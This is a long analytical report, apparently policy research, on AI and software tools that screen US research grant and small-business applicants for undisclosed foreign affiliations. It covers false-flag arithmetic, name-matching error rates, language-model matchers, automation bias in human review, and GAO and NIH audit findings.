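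These searches work best on people whose foreign links are on the public record. They can easily catch a professor who put a Chinese affiliation on a paper but forgot it on the form, but they may find nothing on one who agreed to keep a contract secret. A tool could therefore flag many real paperwork errors and still miss the cases that most worry the government. Experts gave a similar warning about the Pentagon's plans, Federal Times reported, saying that real espionage may go unnoticed if AI misclassifies research partnerships and humans do not make the final judgment.

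NSF also restricts how its staff may search. They can, for example, search for everyone who won an award in 2020 and has published with institutions in a country of concern, because that search treats all award holders alike. They may not select people by nationality, citizenship, names typical of an ethnic group, or the country where they earned their doctorate. These rules cannot prevent the unintended bias that comes from mixing up people who share a common surname. To detect that bias, an agency would have to compare its error rates across groups of applicants.

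### Summary, score and decision

A search can return hundreds of pages about one person, and a language model can condense them into a paragraph. Its typical errors are inventing facts and dropping qualifications. For example, it might change "a W. Zhang, possibly the applicant, appears on a staff page" to "the applicant holds a post in Xi'an", and a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot see the change.

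The tool may then combine its findings into a score. The main danger at this step is counting the same evidence more than once. If Scopus, Web of Science and a university's website all repeat the same wrong affiliation, the tool may treat them as three independent confirmations.

Finally, the case goes to a person. The Pentagon's background-check agency plans to divide the work this way for security clearances. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. But these decisions determine what the human sees, and their errors accumulate. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, only 77% of cases are processed without a mistake.

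Agencies differ in what they do next. At NSF, only a central security office may look into such concerns, and the program staff who judge proposals may not let these concerns affect the scientific review. The office can ask the applicant's institution to explain a discrepancy within 30 days, and it tells the institution to take no action against the scientist in the meantime. In 2024 the Department of Defense set up a longer process for small companies, in which reviewers referred those that might be under foreign control to counterintelligence staff and a board considered every company rated medium risk or higher. The 2026 law led to a new program with updated criteria, according to *Foreign Risk Evaluation (FRE) Program*, a page from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office.

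The official can approve the award, refuse it or attach a condition, such as ending an outside appointment. A reviewer can err by accepting a false match or by clearing a real tie because the applicant's explanation sounds plausible. A condition imposed because of a false flag can make a scientist give up a harmless collaboration, which is a loss even though the agency's records show an award.

### What a flag means when real cases are rare

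Even a fairly accurate tool produces mostly false flags if few applicants have a link that warrants action. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 10 have such a link, a base rate of 1%. A tool that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 9 of the 10, plus about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of the roughly 59 people flagged would have a link that warrants action, a positive predictive value of about 15%.

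Even if the tool caught all 10 real cases, their share of the flagged applicants would rise only to 17%. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% of innocent applicants would instead raise it to 48%. A department buying such a tool should therefore ask how many innocent people it flags before asking how many real cases it finds.

Human review can also remove false flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and clear 80% of the false ones. About 8 true and 10 false flags remain, and the share of flags that are correct rises to 45%. If reviewers mostly accept the tool's flags and clear only 20% of the false ones, about 40 false flags remain and the share is 17%, barely higher than with no review. Either kind of review could satisfy the department's rule that an employee must validate AI results.

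The base rate matters as much as the quality of the review. The next table uses the same error rates and varies only the number of applicants with a link that warrants action.

| Real cases per 1,000 applicants | Tool alone | With careful review | With weak review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 15% | 45% | 17% |
| 50 | 49% | 81% | 52% |
| 100 | 67% | 90% | 69% |

The same tool could therefore be nearly useless in one program and quite reliable in another. Programs also differ in which links warrant action, so a flag for the same declared post in China could be a true positive for a small company and a false positive for a university center.

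Applications that name many people are more likely to produce a false flag. If the tool wrongly flags 5% of individuals, and its errors are independent, a company with five innocent key people has a 23% chance of at least one false flag. For a university consortium with 30, the chance is 79%. An agency that held up every flagged application would delay most large consortia for no reason.

Reviewers in small programs may also go several years without seeing a real case, which gives them little chance to learn what one looks like. The department expects twelve first-phase small-business winners. If 1% of companies have a link that warrants action, there is an 89% chance that none of the twelve has one, and in such a year every flag on a winner would be false.

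Screening can still be useful. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the tool reduces the number officials must examine closely from 1,000 to 59 and still finds 9 of the 10 real cases. Its positive predictive value of 15% is acceptable for deciding whom to ask about, but far too low for deciding whom to refuse. If a flag leads to an email asking the university to confirm a job, the 50 false flags take some staff time and cause some awkward conversations. If it leads to a refusal without explanation, 50 applicants lose funding because of a mistake.

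### Why the true base rate is hard to know

The 1% in the example is an assumption. No agency appears to have measured the real figure, and often nobody has checked the disclosures. According to C4ISRNET, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2025 that disclosures went unchecked because the department had not asked for enough staff to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards.

Counting flags is a poor way to estimate how many applicants have real links. GAO counted more than 1,700 possible foreign risks in over 28,000 small-business proposals at five agencies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* (2026), but these were not confirmed links. With the error rates in the example, a tenfold increase in real links, from one to ten per 1,000 applicants, would raise the number of flags only from about 51 to about 59.

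The base rate also changes. It rises when Congress adds grounds for refusal or an agency adds an institution to a list, even if no applicant has done anything new. It may fall once scientists learn about the screening and either disclose more or stop applying. The tool would then be working as a deterrent, but a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

The most direct way to measure the base rate is to investigate a random sample of applicants thoroughly, whether or not the tool has flagged them. The Pentagon has introduced annual spot checks of some research awards, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. These could provide an estimate if the Pentagon chose the awards at random and published the results. The sample would have to be large, because even if investigators checked 300 applicants and found no real cases, the true rate could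 still be as high as 1%. At twelve first-phase small-business awards a year, the Transportation Department would need 25 years to check 300 winners, so it would have to check unsuccessful applicants as well or pool its results with other agencies. The estimate would also be too low if investigators missed well-hidden contracts.

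## Experiments on name matching, language models and human review

Researchers have tested most parts of a screening system for foreign links, though usually for other purposes, such as keeping university publication records or checking bank customers against sanctions lists. The tests cover programs that tell apart authors with the same name, language models that compare records, and people who check a machine's answers. Error rates vary greatly with the quality of the records and the kind of name.

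### Telling authors apart

A scientific paper often gives only an author's surname and initial, such as W. Zhang. An older study, *Ethnicity-based name partitioning for author name disambiguation using supervised machine learning*, used collections of publication records whose true authors were already known. The table shows how many pairs of records with the same surname and first initial belong to different people.

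| Type of name | GESIS collection | KISTI collection | AMiner collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79% | 80% | 66% |
| Korean | 54% | 86% | no figure |
| Indian | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| German | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| English | 12% | 36% | 15% |

Two records with the same surname and initial usually belong to one person if the surname is English, but to different people if it is Chinese. These results depend on which names each collection includes and how many papers each author wrote, so they are not error rates for science as a whole.

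Matching programs improve on this by also comparing co-authors, titles and journals. The same study trained four programs with and without information about the ethnic group that each name suggests. On the KISTI collection, a program using logistic regression, a standard statistical method, found 30% of the true matches without that information and 69% with it. It also wrongly merged more of the pairs that belonged to different people, 13% instead of 7%. Such errors might matter less in a library than in research security, where each one can attribute a stranger's job in China to an applicant. Sorting names by ethnic group would also be hard to reconcile with rules like NSF's, which forbid staff from selecting people by names typical of an ethnic group. Splink can avoid that problem by adjusting for how common each name is.

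When records are good, the gap in error rates between Asian and Caucasian names is small. *Author Disambiguation in PubMed* compares the results of Author-ity, a system that sorts biomedical papers by author, with the files of 24,817 scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. On average, 0.88% of the papers that Author-ity attributed to scientists with Asian names belonged to someone else, against 0.41% for scientists with Caucasian names. But the test covered research done in the United States, while a search for undeclared foreign jobs depends on records from abroad.

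*ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (2021) later tested the same system on 245,755 authors with ORCID iDs and also found 99% precision. Matching on surname and first initial alone had 84% precision. Asian names are underrepresented among ORCID holders, so this test too had fewer of the hardest cases.

### The databases that screening tools search

Large general databases contain many more doubtful records. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (Porter, 2026) compared two databases with the publication records of 30 universities, which researchers or their colleagues mostly confirm by hand. The databases were OpenAlex, a free index of scientific papers, and Dimensions, whose owner sells research security tools. The universities' records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to their staff and 69.6% of those that Dimensions attributed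 to them.

An unconfirmed paper may still be correctly attributed, because the universities' records are incomplete and Porter did not check a sample by hand. But some errors are clear. In OpenAlex, 137,947 author profiles each list more than 40 institutions, which is hard to explain by a single career. Dimensions has 4,166 such profiles. The confirmed shares were also lower, at 36.4% and 54.5%, for researchers whom the databases had apparently confused with a co-author, usually one with the same surname. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns both Dimensions and the software that holds the universities' records, so the ranking of the two databases deserves more caution than the finding that both have many doubtful profiles.

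One profile in the OpenAlex database, for "Xiaohong Chen", has 19,030 publications, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). It almost certainly combines many people. A tool that relied on this profile could link an applicant called Xiaohong Chen to the employers of all the others. OpenAlex profiles commonly list dozens of institutions, many of which have no connection to the author, according to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database.

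Publication dates are unreliable too. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) reports that OpenAlex and a commercial database gave different publication years for 162 of 463 papers. A wrong year could move an old affiliation into the five-year period that Pentagon reviewers consider.

Author profiles are much more accurate for some groups of researchers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) checked 100 OpenAlex author profiles by hand and found that 96% contained only the author's own papers. These researchers had published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part.

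Common East Asian surnames make authors hard to tell apart in transportation research, as in other fields. In *Beyond coauthorship*, Choi (2026) assembled 120,323 transportation papers by 168,090 authors, 43% of whom had no ORCID iD. After extensive cleaning, the main remaining problem was authors without an iD who shared a common East Asian surname. Choi found no misattributed papers among the 30 most central authors and thought the problem affected only a small number of names. The director of a University Transportation Center probably resembles those 30 authors, but an engineer at a small company with three papers and no ORCID iD is much easier to confuse with someone else.

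Searching in Chinese characters helps less than one might expect. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, sorted 65,241 Chinese physics papers by author twice, once with names in characters and once in Latin letters. The change to Latin letters reduced 81,177 distinct names to 68,601. Accuracy barely changed, because the program also compared co-authors, institutions, topics and citations. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's matches that are correct) with recall (the share of true matches that it finds):

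F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score was 0.89 with Chinese characters and 0.88 with Latin letters, but the test used only 80 pairs of names, so the difference means little. Two native Chinese speakers labeled the pairs, initially agreeing on only 70 and settling the other ten through discussion. A staff page that gives only a name and a department would be harder for both the program and the people to match, because it has no co-authors or citations to compare.

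### Language models as matchers

The best evidence for language models comes from sanctions lists. The OpenSanctions database combines lists and registers from 293 sources, and its analysts decide which entries refer to the same person or organization. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) used samples of those decisions to test language models and the rule-based program that OpenSanctions had been using. The error rates in the table are derived from the tests in which the models' instructions were not tuned.

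| Matcher | Different entities wrongly matched | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based program | 62% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8.0% |

The rule-based program did badly partly because OpenSanctions set it to catch nearly every possible match and leave the rest to its analysts. The test also left out easy cases, in which the two records had nothing in common. Even so, the program made some glaring errors, such as giving a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two Pakistani men called Khalid Mehmood who had different fathers and different national identity numbers. All the language models in the table have successors, but a newer model is not necessarily better at matching. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, had the best overall score.

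These results may not carry over to a search for undeclared jobs. In the sanctions data, 77% of the pairs were true matches, and the researchers told the models to assume a match unless they found a contradiction. In a search for undeclared jobs, most records under an applicant's name would belong to someone else. A staff page that lists only "W. Zhang, Department of Civil Engineering" contradicts nothing in the application of a civil engineer called Wei Zhang, so a model with that instruction would probably match them. If only 1 in 100 of the records a tool compares with an application belonged to the applicant, a tool with GPT-4o's error rates would be right in only about 20% of its matches, compared with 99% in the sanctions test. An agency that buys a tool should therefore ask what share of the pairs in the supplier's tests were true matches.

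Names in different scripts caused many of the language models' remaining errors, and fewer than 1% of the names in the sanctions data were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script. Older tools do even worse on such names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, compared Splink with EnsembleLink, a new program that combines several small language models with simpler comparisons of spelling. Both used names and birth years to link nearly all of a sample of North Carolina voters correctly. EnsembleLink also matched many names in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and three other languages to their English forms, but Splink matched few. Tools that compare spelling also failed when first and last names were reversed, which often happens with Chinese names.

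Language models are therefore most useful for finding foreign-language pages that might concern an applicant. They have more trouble identifying which papers in a person's publication list are by someone else. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) reports "limited effectiveness" for general-purpose models on two collections of such lists. Checking these lists is closer to what a research security tool does than comparing two sanctions entries is, because papers do not come with birth dates or identity numbers.

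### Bias and invented facts

A language model can still infer an applicant's likely origin from their name when the application omits citizenship and birthplace. Dasanaike asked models to guess the race of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8% of them given the voter's full name and county, and for 82.8% given the name alone. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

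A model that can guess an applicant's origin will not necessarily treat the applicant differently, and Dasanaike did not test whether it does. The direct test is to give a model the same CV under two names, such as Wei Zhang and David Miller, and compare how often it reports a concern. The foreign links must be identical in both versions so that only the name can explain a difference. The test also needs to be repeated with many names and CVs, since a model's answers can vary from one run to the next.

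The matching experiments do not cover summaries either, so they do not show how often a model's summary lists a job the applicant never held or credits the applicant with a co-author's grant. An agency could measure the first error by having the tool summarize people whose careers it has already verified and counting the false jobs. It could measure the second with papers that state which author received each grant. Both tests would cost little compared with a full investigation of each applicant.

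### People who check a machine's answer

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. The participants were 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age. They had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could find the right answer themselves by comparing the picture with a guide.

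When the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%, after adjustment for differences such as age and attitudes to AI. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of all the rounds analyzed. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer, so this does not necessarily show distrust of AI.

If grant reviewers behaved like these participants, they would clear between 82% and 92% of false flags, more than the 80% assumed for careful review in the example with 1,000 applicants. But the example also assumed that reviewers would confirm 90% of true flags, and the participants confirmed far fewer.

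Grant reviewers would probably find a false flag harder to resist than the participants did. The participants gave their own answer first and had the evidence in front of them, but a reviewer may see the tool's conclusion first and have to find the original page, perhaps in Chinese, to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. People with a more favorable view of AI were also less likely to correct them. An agency could make checking easier by showing the original page beside each flag, and could ask reviewers to record what they think the page means before they see the tool's conclusion.

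In his model, Porter assumes that investigating a doubtful paper takes between 1 and 15 minutes. He places research security at the slow end because reviewers do not know the people they are checking. Nobody appears to have measured these times. At 15 minutes each, ten doubtful papers for each of 30 key people in a university consortium would take 75 hours. Porter also notes that people's judgment gets worse over a long session. Radiologists, for example, detect abnormalities less accurately at the end of a long day.

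Experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. Research security staff are more like the experts than the online workers, as long as they have time to do the work properly and can read the records.

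Reviewers also need to know how good the tool is. In the aircraft exercise, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trained reviewers may therefore make good use of a tool's test results, but only if the agency has tested the tool and shares the results.

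A more accurate tool can lead to worse checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If most of a tool's flags are false, reviewers might instead learn to dismiss them all, including the rare true one. An agency could check this by occasionally mixing in test cases with known answers and seeing how reviewers handle them.

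There is less evidence from real government decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a tool that assessed defendants' risk but later drifted back toward their earlier practice. It also describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. The Kentucky result suggests that a trial of a screening tool should last longer than a few weeks, because reviewers may use the tool differently once they are familiar with it. The Transportation Department's rule on human validation does not address these issues.

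### Cattler's and Stoff's views

Two specialists who spoke to C4ISRNET about the Pentagon's plans to screen academics disagree on how much of the work computers should do. David Cattler led the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, until September 2025. He argues that the Pentagon needs automation because it funds so many researchers and receives so many duplicate alerts, and that automation "improves the signal within that noise". He sees the tools as support for human analysts, who assess context and intent, and calls the combination "incredibly powerful".

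Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese linguist who spent 18 years as an intelligence analyst, now heads the nonprofit Center for Research Security and Integrity. He would use AI for "unsophisticated, labor-intensive tasks", such as comparing the foreign organizations listed on a disclosure form with government blacklists. He would still have people inspect the results, and he thinks the Pentagon needs more staff who know the relevant languages, cultures and research rules.

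The experiments support Cattler's first claim when the records are good. In the sanctions test, GPT-4o wrongly matched 4% of the pairs that were different, compared with 62% for the rule-based program, and it missed only slightly more true matches. That would save analysts a lot of work. The claim is weaker for publication databases, where a tool may start from a profile that already combines several people. More alerts from such a source would add false alarms.

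His second claim has less support. None of these experiments compares a reviewer using a screening tool with either the reviewer or the tool alone. The aircraft exercise shows that people often reject correct advice as well as accept wrong advice, so adding a person does not guarantee a better decision. Combining a person and a computer works well when they make different mistakes and the person can look at the original evidence, but it adds little if the person reads only the computer's summary.

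Stoff is right that people need to inspect the work, since even the best matchers made mistakes that a second look at the records could catch. The results for experts also support his call for specialist staff, although none of the studies tested whether reviewers who read Chinese handle flags better than those who don't. But he may draw the line between simple and difficult work in the wrong place. The rule-based program made most of its mistakes on tasks like comparing names with a blacklist, which sounds simple. Finding a foreign-language version of a name takes knowledge of languages, and EnsembleLink did this much better than tools that only compare spelling.

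On this evidence, it would be sensible to have AI search widely, in any language, and suggest possible matches, and to have a person who can read the original record decide whether it concerns the applicant and what it means. Cattler and Stoff would probably both accept this and disagree mainly over how many specialists the agency has to hire.

### Ties that leave no public record

All the matching tests use records that already exist. Smith and colleagues deliberately left out attempts to evade sanctions, and the publication studies start from papers that authors signed with their own names. A tool could therefore score 99% on such tests and still miss every applicant who hides their ties well.

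An agency could use past investigations to measure how well a screening tool detects hidden contracts. It could take cases in which investigators confirmed such a contract, give the tool only the information that was public before the investigation began, and count how many it flags. The test would also need to include similar scientists with no hidden contract, because otherwise a tool that flagged everyone would appear perfect. The Transportation Department does not appear to have published any test of its own tool.

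## Audits of foreign-risk checks at other agencies

On November 19, 2026, GAO published an audit of how five agencies check small companies that apply for research money. The agencies were the Air Force, the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA and NSF, according to EconoTimes, and the auditors chose them by the number of awards they made in fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, the agencies checked more than 28,000 SBIR and STTR proposals and identified more than 1,700 possible foreign risks, along with more than 11,000 other risks in areas such as patents and cybersecurity. The Transportation Department was not one of the five, so these figures do not cover its screening.

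The five agencies work in broadly the same way. A company fills in a standard form about its foreign affiliations and financial support. The agency then verifies the form with analytical tools or a counterintelligence review, rates the risk, and decides whether to make the award, attach conditions or refuse it. Some agencies track this in automated systems and others in spreadsheets. In one case a researcher held a current professorship in China, and in another a company did not list on its form a business entity it maintained abroad.

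The figures end in September 2025, seven months before Congress made some foreign ties enough on their own to justify refusal, so a similar flag today could do a company more harm.

### Why six flags per 100 proposals does not mean 6% of applicants are risky

Dividing 1,700 flags by 28,000 proposals gives about 6 flags per 100 proposals. But one proposal can have several flags, for example for an investor, a subsidiary and an engineer's second job. If a company submits ten proposals, a single Chinese subsidiary might be counted ten times. The agencies also differ in size and method. The Air Force alone received more than 10,000 proposals in fiscal 2024, so the way it counts probably affects the total substantially.

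Even with exactly one flag per proposal, the figure would not give the base rate. The number of flags depends on how many real links there are, how many of them the check catches and how many innocent proposals it flags by mistake:

flag rate = (base rate × share of real links caught) + ((1 − base rate) × share of other proposals wrongly flagged)

The audit gives only the left side of this equation, about 61 flags per 1,000 proposals. The table assumes that the agencies catch 90% of real links and shows three situations that would each produce that rate.

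| Real links per 1,000 proposals | Other proposals wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 15% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 74% |

The agencies could therefore be wrong about nearly every flag or right about most of them. The true share of risky proposals could also exceed 6%. It would be about 12% if the agencies caught only half of the real links and never flagged anyone by mistake.

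GAO's summary of the audit does not say how many awards agencies refused or made conditional because of foreign risk. A partial substitute comes from an earlier audit in the series, in which the Air Force told GAO that it had referred 321 proposals to its Office of Special Investigations for counterintelligence reasons between March 2023 and June 2025. That is about 1.4% of proposals, if they arrived at the 2024 rate throughout the period. A referral indicates only suspicion, but an investigator is likely to look at the proposal more closely than a program office would.

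### What agencies did with the risks they found

In November 2024, GAO described individual cases from the first year or so of these checks. The auditors chose the cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common each outcome is.

| Agency | What the check found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | The company paid for the work of a foreign graduate student who had no affiliation with a country of concern | Award |
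| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Several people on the application had published with co-authors abroad | Award without conditions |
| Education | One person had studied in a country of concern but had no affiliation there in the past 10 years | Award without conditions |
| NASA | A firm partly owned by a Chinese state aerospace and defense corporation held a small stake | Award with closer monitoring |
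| Agriculture | A key person had not disclosed foreign relationships and activities | Award after the company removed that person |
| NIH | The lead scientist had "likely" received money from a malign Chinese talent program and had not disclosed it | Refusal |
| Air Force | The company had patents with a Chinese government-affiliated university and had not disclosed Chinese venture capital | Refusal |

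The first three cases all count as identified risks, although the agency in each case decided there was no cause for concern. If many of the 1,700 flags are like these, that total mostly measures the amount of foreign contact in American research.

Agencies more often told the auditors about refusing risky applicants than about funding them with conditions. The Air Force typically refuses. Its officials said that conditions take a lot of staff time for following up on reports, visiting the company and carrying out audits, and that large amounts of protected information could be lost if the conditions fail. This argument is reasonable when the risk is real, but an agency that is short of staff also ends up refusing wrongly flagged companies because refusal takes less work than supervision. A tool that produces more flags without adding staff would make this problem worse.

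Failing to disclose a foreign tie can also count against an applicant more than the tie itself. The Department of Homeland Security refused one company because it had not disclosed its foreign affiliations, even though the project's results were to be shared internationally and the ties were unlikely to pose any risk. This makes a false match by a screening tool more harmful. If the software attributes a stranger's job in Wuhan to an engineer, the engineer appears both to have a Chinese affiliation and to have failed to disclose it.

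Agencies made different decisions on similar facts. NASA accepted and monitored a small stake linked to a Chinese state arms company, while the Agriculture Department refused an applicant with investors in China. The size of the investments or the technology may explain the difference, but an agency still can't treat another agency's past refusals as correct answers when it trains or tests a screening tool.

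### What the audits found at the Transportation Department

The earlier audits covered all 11 agencies with small-business research programs and are the best public evidence on how Transportation vets applicants. All 11 had set up checks by June 2023, as the law required. As of August 2024, Transportation had not finished its first full round of awards under the new rules. Besides the graduate student, GAO described a company that disclosed a subsidiary in Canada. The department kept the application in the competition because Canada is not a country of concern.

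Officials in the department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, told the auditors that they vet the key people named in SBIR proposals, so at least some of the background checking took place outside the program office. The inspector general would normally be the right office to audit an AI screening tool, but if it still does this vetting, it would be auditing a process in which it takes part.

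Transportation was also one of five agencies that did not use counterintelligence analysis in these reviews. The agencies variously said that they lacked the resources, worked mainly with unclassified or public information, or had not needed the help. The auditors did not specify which agency gave which reason. A tool suited to such reviews would search public and commercial records.

In January 2026 GAO compared the 11 agencies' procedures with 12 best practices from the Small Business Administration. Transportation fully followed ten, including using several sources of information, writing down its approach, and keeping a spreadsheet showing whether staff had assessed each award for cybersecurity, patents, employees and foreign ownership. It only partly followed the practice on covered individuals, because it explained who they were in an internal plan but not in anything applicants could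 read. A company could have left a consultant off the form without knowing that the department expected the name. The department agreed to fix this and appears to have done so in its June 2026 solicitation, which counts subcontractors and consultants as key personnel.

The auditors did not rate Transportation on the twelfth practice, which is referring serious cases to enforcement authorities. As of July 2025, it had made no referrals, and neither had seven other agencies. The agencies said no risk had been serious enough. That is plausible in a program with about a dozen first-phase winners a year, but a check that missed everything would also lead to no referrals.

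The same audit identifies one automated tool that the department and five other agencies use. This commercial product examines a company's computer systems from the outside and calculates a cybersecurity score from ten factors, including network security and exposure to social engineering (tricking staff into giving access). The score estimates how likely hackers are to break in, so it is of little use for finding out whether an engineer holds a post in China. Nothing connects this product with the AI screening in Graham's article.

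There is also little evidence that the tool works. The Air Force's Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, which first deployed it for some of these agencies, concluded in June 2025 that the tool's scoring matched the 15 security controls in federal contracting rules. That shows the tool covers relevant things, but not that companies with bad scores suffer more break-ins. Agriculture Department officials have access to a tool that grades applicants' cybersecurity, but they do not find the grade useful or treat it as a deciding factor.

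Products with a wider scope were already on the market in 2024. All 11 agencies told GAO that they had bought or were exploring commercial tools for these reviews. Some of these tools use AI to create dashboards that rate a company's risk in real time, in categories such as finance and foreign influence. Transportation was therefore interested in this kind of software about two years before the October 2026 article, although GAO did not say which products the department considered.

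None of the 12 best practices calls for agencies to find out how often their flags are wrong, but one calls for tracking the cost of the reviews, the delays they cause and the number of proposals they prevent from going ahead. GAO found that Transportation compiles such figures, so the department may already know how many small companies it has turned away over foreign ties. It could publish that number without naming the companies.

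### The same applicant under different rules

When a company applies to several agencies, each may check a different set of people. In the January 2026 audit, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told GAO that it covers every employee of the applicant, but this was not in any written policy. The Energy Department includes graduate students and consultants if they have significant roles. The Agriculture Department assumed applicants would understand that its checks cover subcontractors. An agency that checks everyone will raise more flags than one that checks only the lead scientist, even for identical applicants.

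Agencies also disagree about what to tell applicants. The Small Business Administration wants agencies to explain that disclosing a foreign tie does not automatically mean refusal, so that companies are less afraid to be honest. Transportation says this in its solicitation and on the form. Homeland Security declined because some ties can disqualify a company, so it thought the statement would be inaccurate. The auditors recommended in January that it add the statement anyway. Congress changed the law three months later, and Homeland Security's position is now the stronger one for companies with subsidiaries or research affiliations in a country of concern.

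NSF has published the most detailed rules for screening its university grants, but this audit found problems in its small-business program. Some staff collected the disclosure form through a web portal and others by email. The grant management system did not show how staff had assessed risks or what they had concluded. NSF officials said they did not need a single document to track the process. Good software and good written rules in one part of an agency evidently do not guarantee an orderly process in another, and the same might be true of Transportation's university grants and small-business contracts.

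All the agencies also told GAO in 2024 that the new reviews made it harder to notify applicants on schedule. Energy, Education and NOAA needed waivers from the 90-day deadline, at least partly for this reason. NASA responded by developing software for the initial screening of disclosure forms, so that staff could concentrate on companies that raised a concern. It hoped eventually to review all proposals instead of only the likely winners. That would catch problems earlier, but it would also expose many more innocent companies to possible screening errors.

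### Records that do not match

Some of this unevenness predates the small-business law. In January 2024 GAO reported on its attempt to find out whether federal research money had gone to foreign entities of concern. It searched the public database of government spending for the names and addresses on government lists. The lists often lacked an address or a date of birth, and the spending database had no dates of birth to compare. Agencies collect more details from applicants, such as phone numbers, but do not publish all of them. An agency that screens its own applicants therefore has an advantage over an outside auditor, as long as it uses those details.

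The search also showed that NASA had recorded $710 million in payments to the Russian space agency as research, although most of the money was for launching and landing people and cargo for the International Space Station. A screening program would have identified the recipient and country correctly but overstated how much American research money went to Russia.

Agencies found foreign ownership especially hard to trace. Officials at two agencies said they used analytical tools to trace it, but they did not share their methods with other agencies. The trade publication ExecutiveGov also highlighted the finding that agencies did not all use the same tools. Guidance from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy did not cover foreign ownership or control, which the office told GAO it handled case by case. GAO recommended that the office help agencies share information, and the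 office agreed.

Progress since then has been patchy. In January 2025 the Small Business Administration began holding meetings about these reviews every two months, where agencies discussed topics such as centralized screening tools. Officials told GAO that by March the discussion had shifted to the law that would renew the programs.

### Allegations and confirmed violations at NIH

NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research, is the only agency with published figures on both suspected foreign interference and the outcomes of those cases. From 2017 through 2025, it received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference involving people on its awards, according to an audit that GAO released on October 16, 2026. NIH found disclosure violations in 264 cases, or 38%. NIH or the university took action in 223 of those, such as barring the person from NIH awards, and neither took action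 in the other 41.

The 38% is the closest figure in these audits to a positive predictive value, but an AI tool that screens every applicant is unlikely to match it. The 697 cases began with allegations, so someone already had a reason for concern. Real cases are much rarer among applicants as a whole. Some of the other 433 allegations may have been impossible to prove or still open, rather than false. A disclosure violation may also mean only that a scientist left a foreign grant off a form, not that they committed theft or espionage.

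NIH (2026) also breaks down 273 cases in which it contacted the scientist's institution. The concern came from within NIH in 135 cases, from the institution in 85 and from the FBI in 53. If the two sets of figures are comparable, NIH dropped more than half of the allegations without contacting the institution. This early sorting protects scientists from unfounded suspicion, and they would lose that protection if an agency sent every automated flag straight to a university.

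Valdez, an NIH official, told the House science committee that allegations peaked in 2018 and 2019 and fell sharply from 2020. Institutions themselves reported just over 10% of cases in the early years but 31% of the 273 cases overall, so self-reporting must have become more common later. Allegations may have fallen because scientists now disclose more, because fewer of them have foreign posts, or because people have stopped looking as hard, and the numbers are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

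NIH relies heavily on what researchers and institutions report. It checks certain required sources before making an award, but GAO found that it generally does not verify disclosures further unless it receives an allegation. This leaves a gap, because a scientist who hides a contract well may never be the subject of an allegation. Automated screening could narrow the gap by comparing disclosure forms with publications. But NIH does not require scientists to disclose all their past affiliations, so a tool that treated every old job missing from a form as an omission would flag scientists for leaving out jobs they did not have to report.

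NIH is stricter with small companies. In the January 2026 audit of small-business programs, NIH reported using six software tools to assess applicants' cybersecurity. At least one can show whether a company's internet address operates from a country of concern. That result can mislead, because an employee who checks email on a trip to Shanghai may leave the same trace as an office there.

### Safeguards against discrimination

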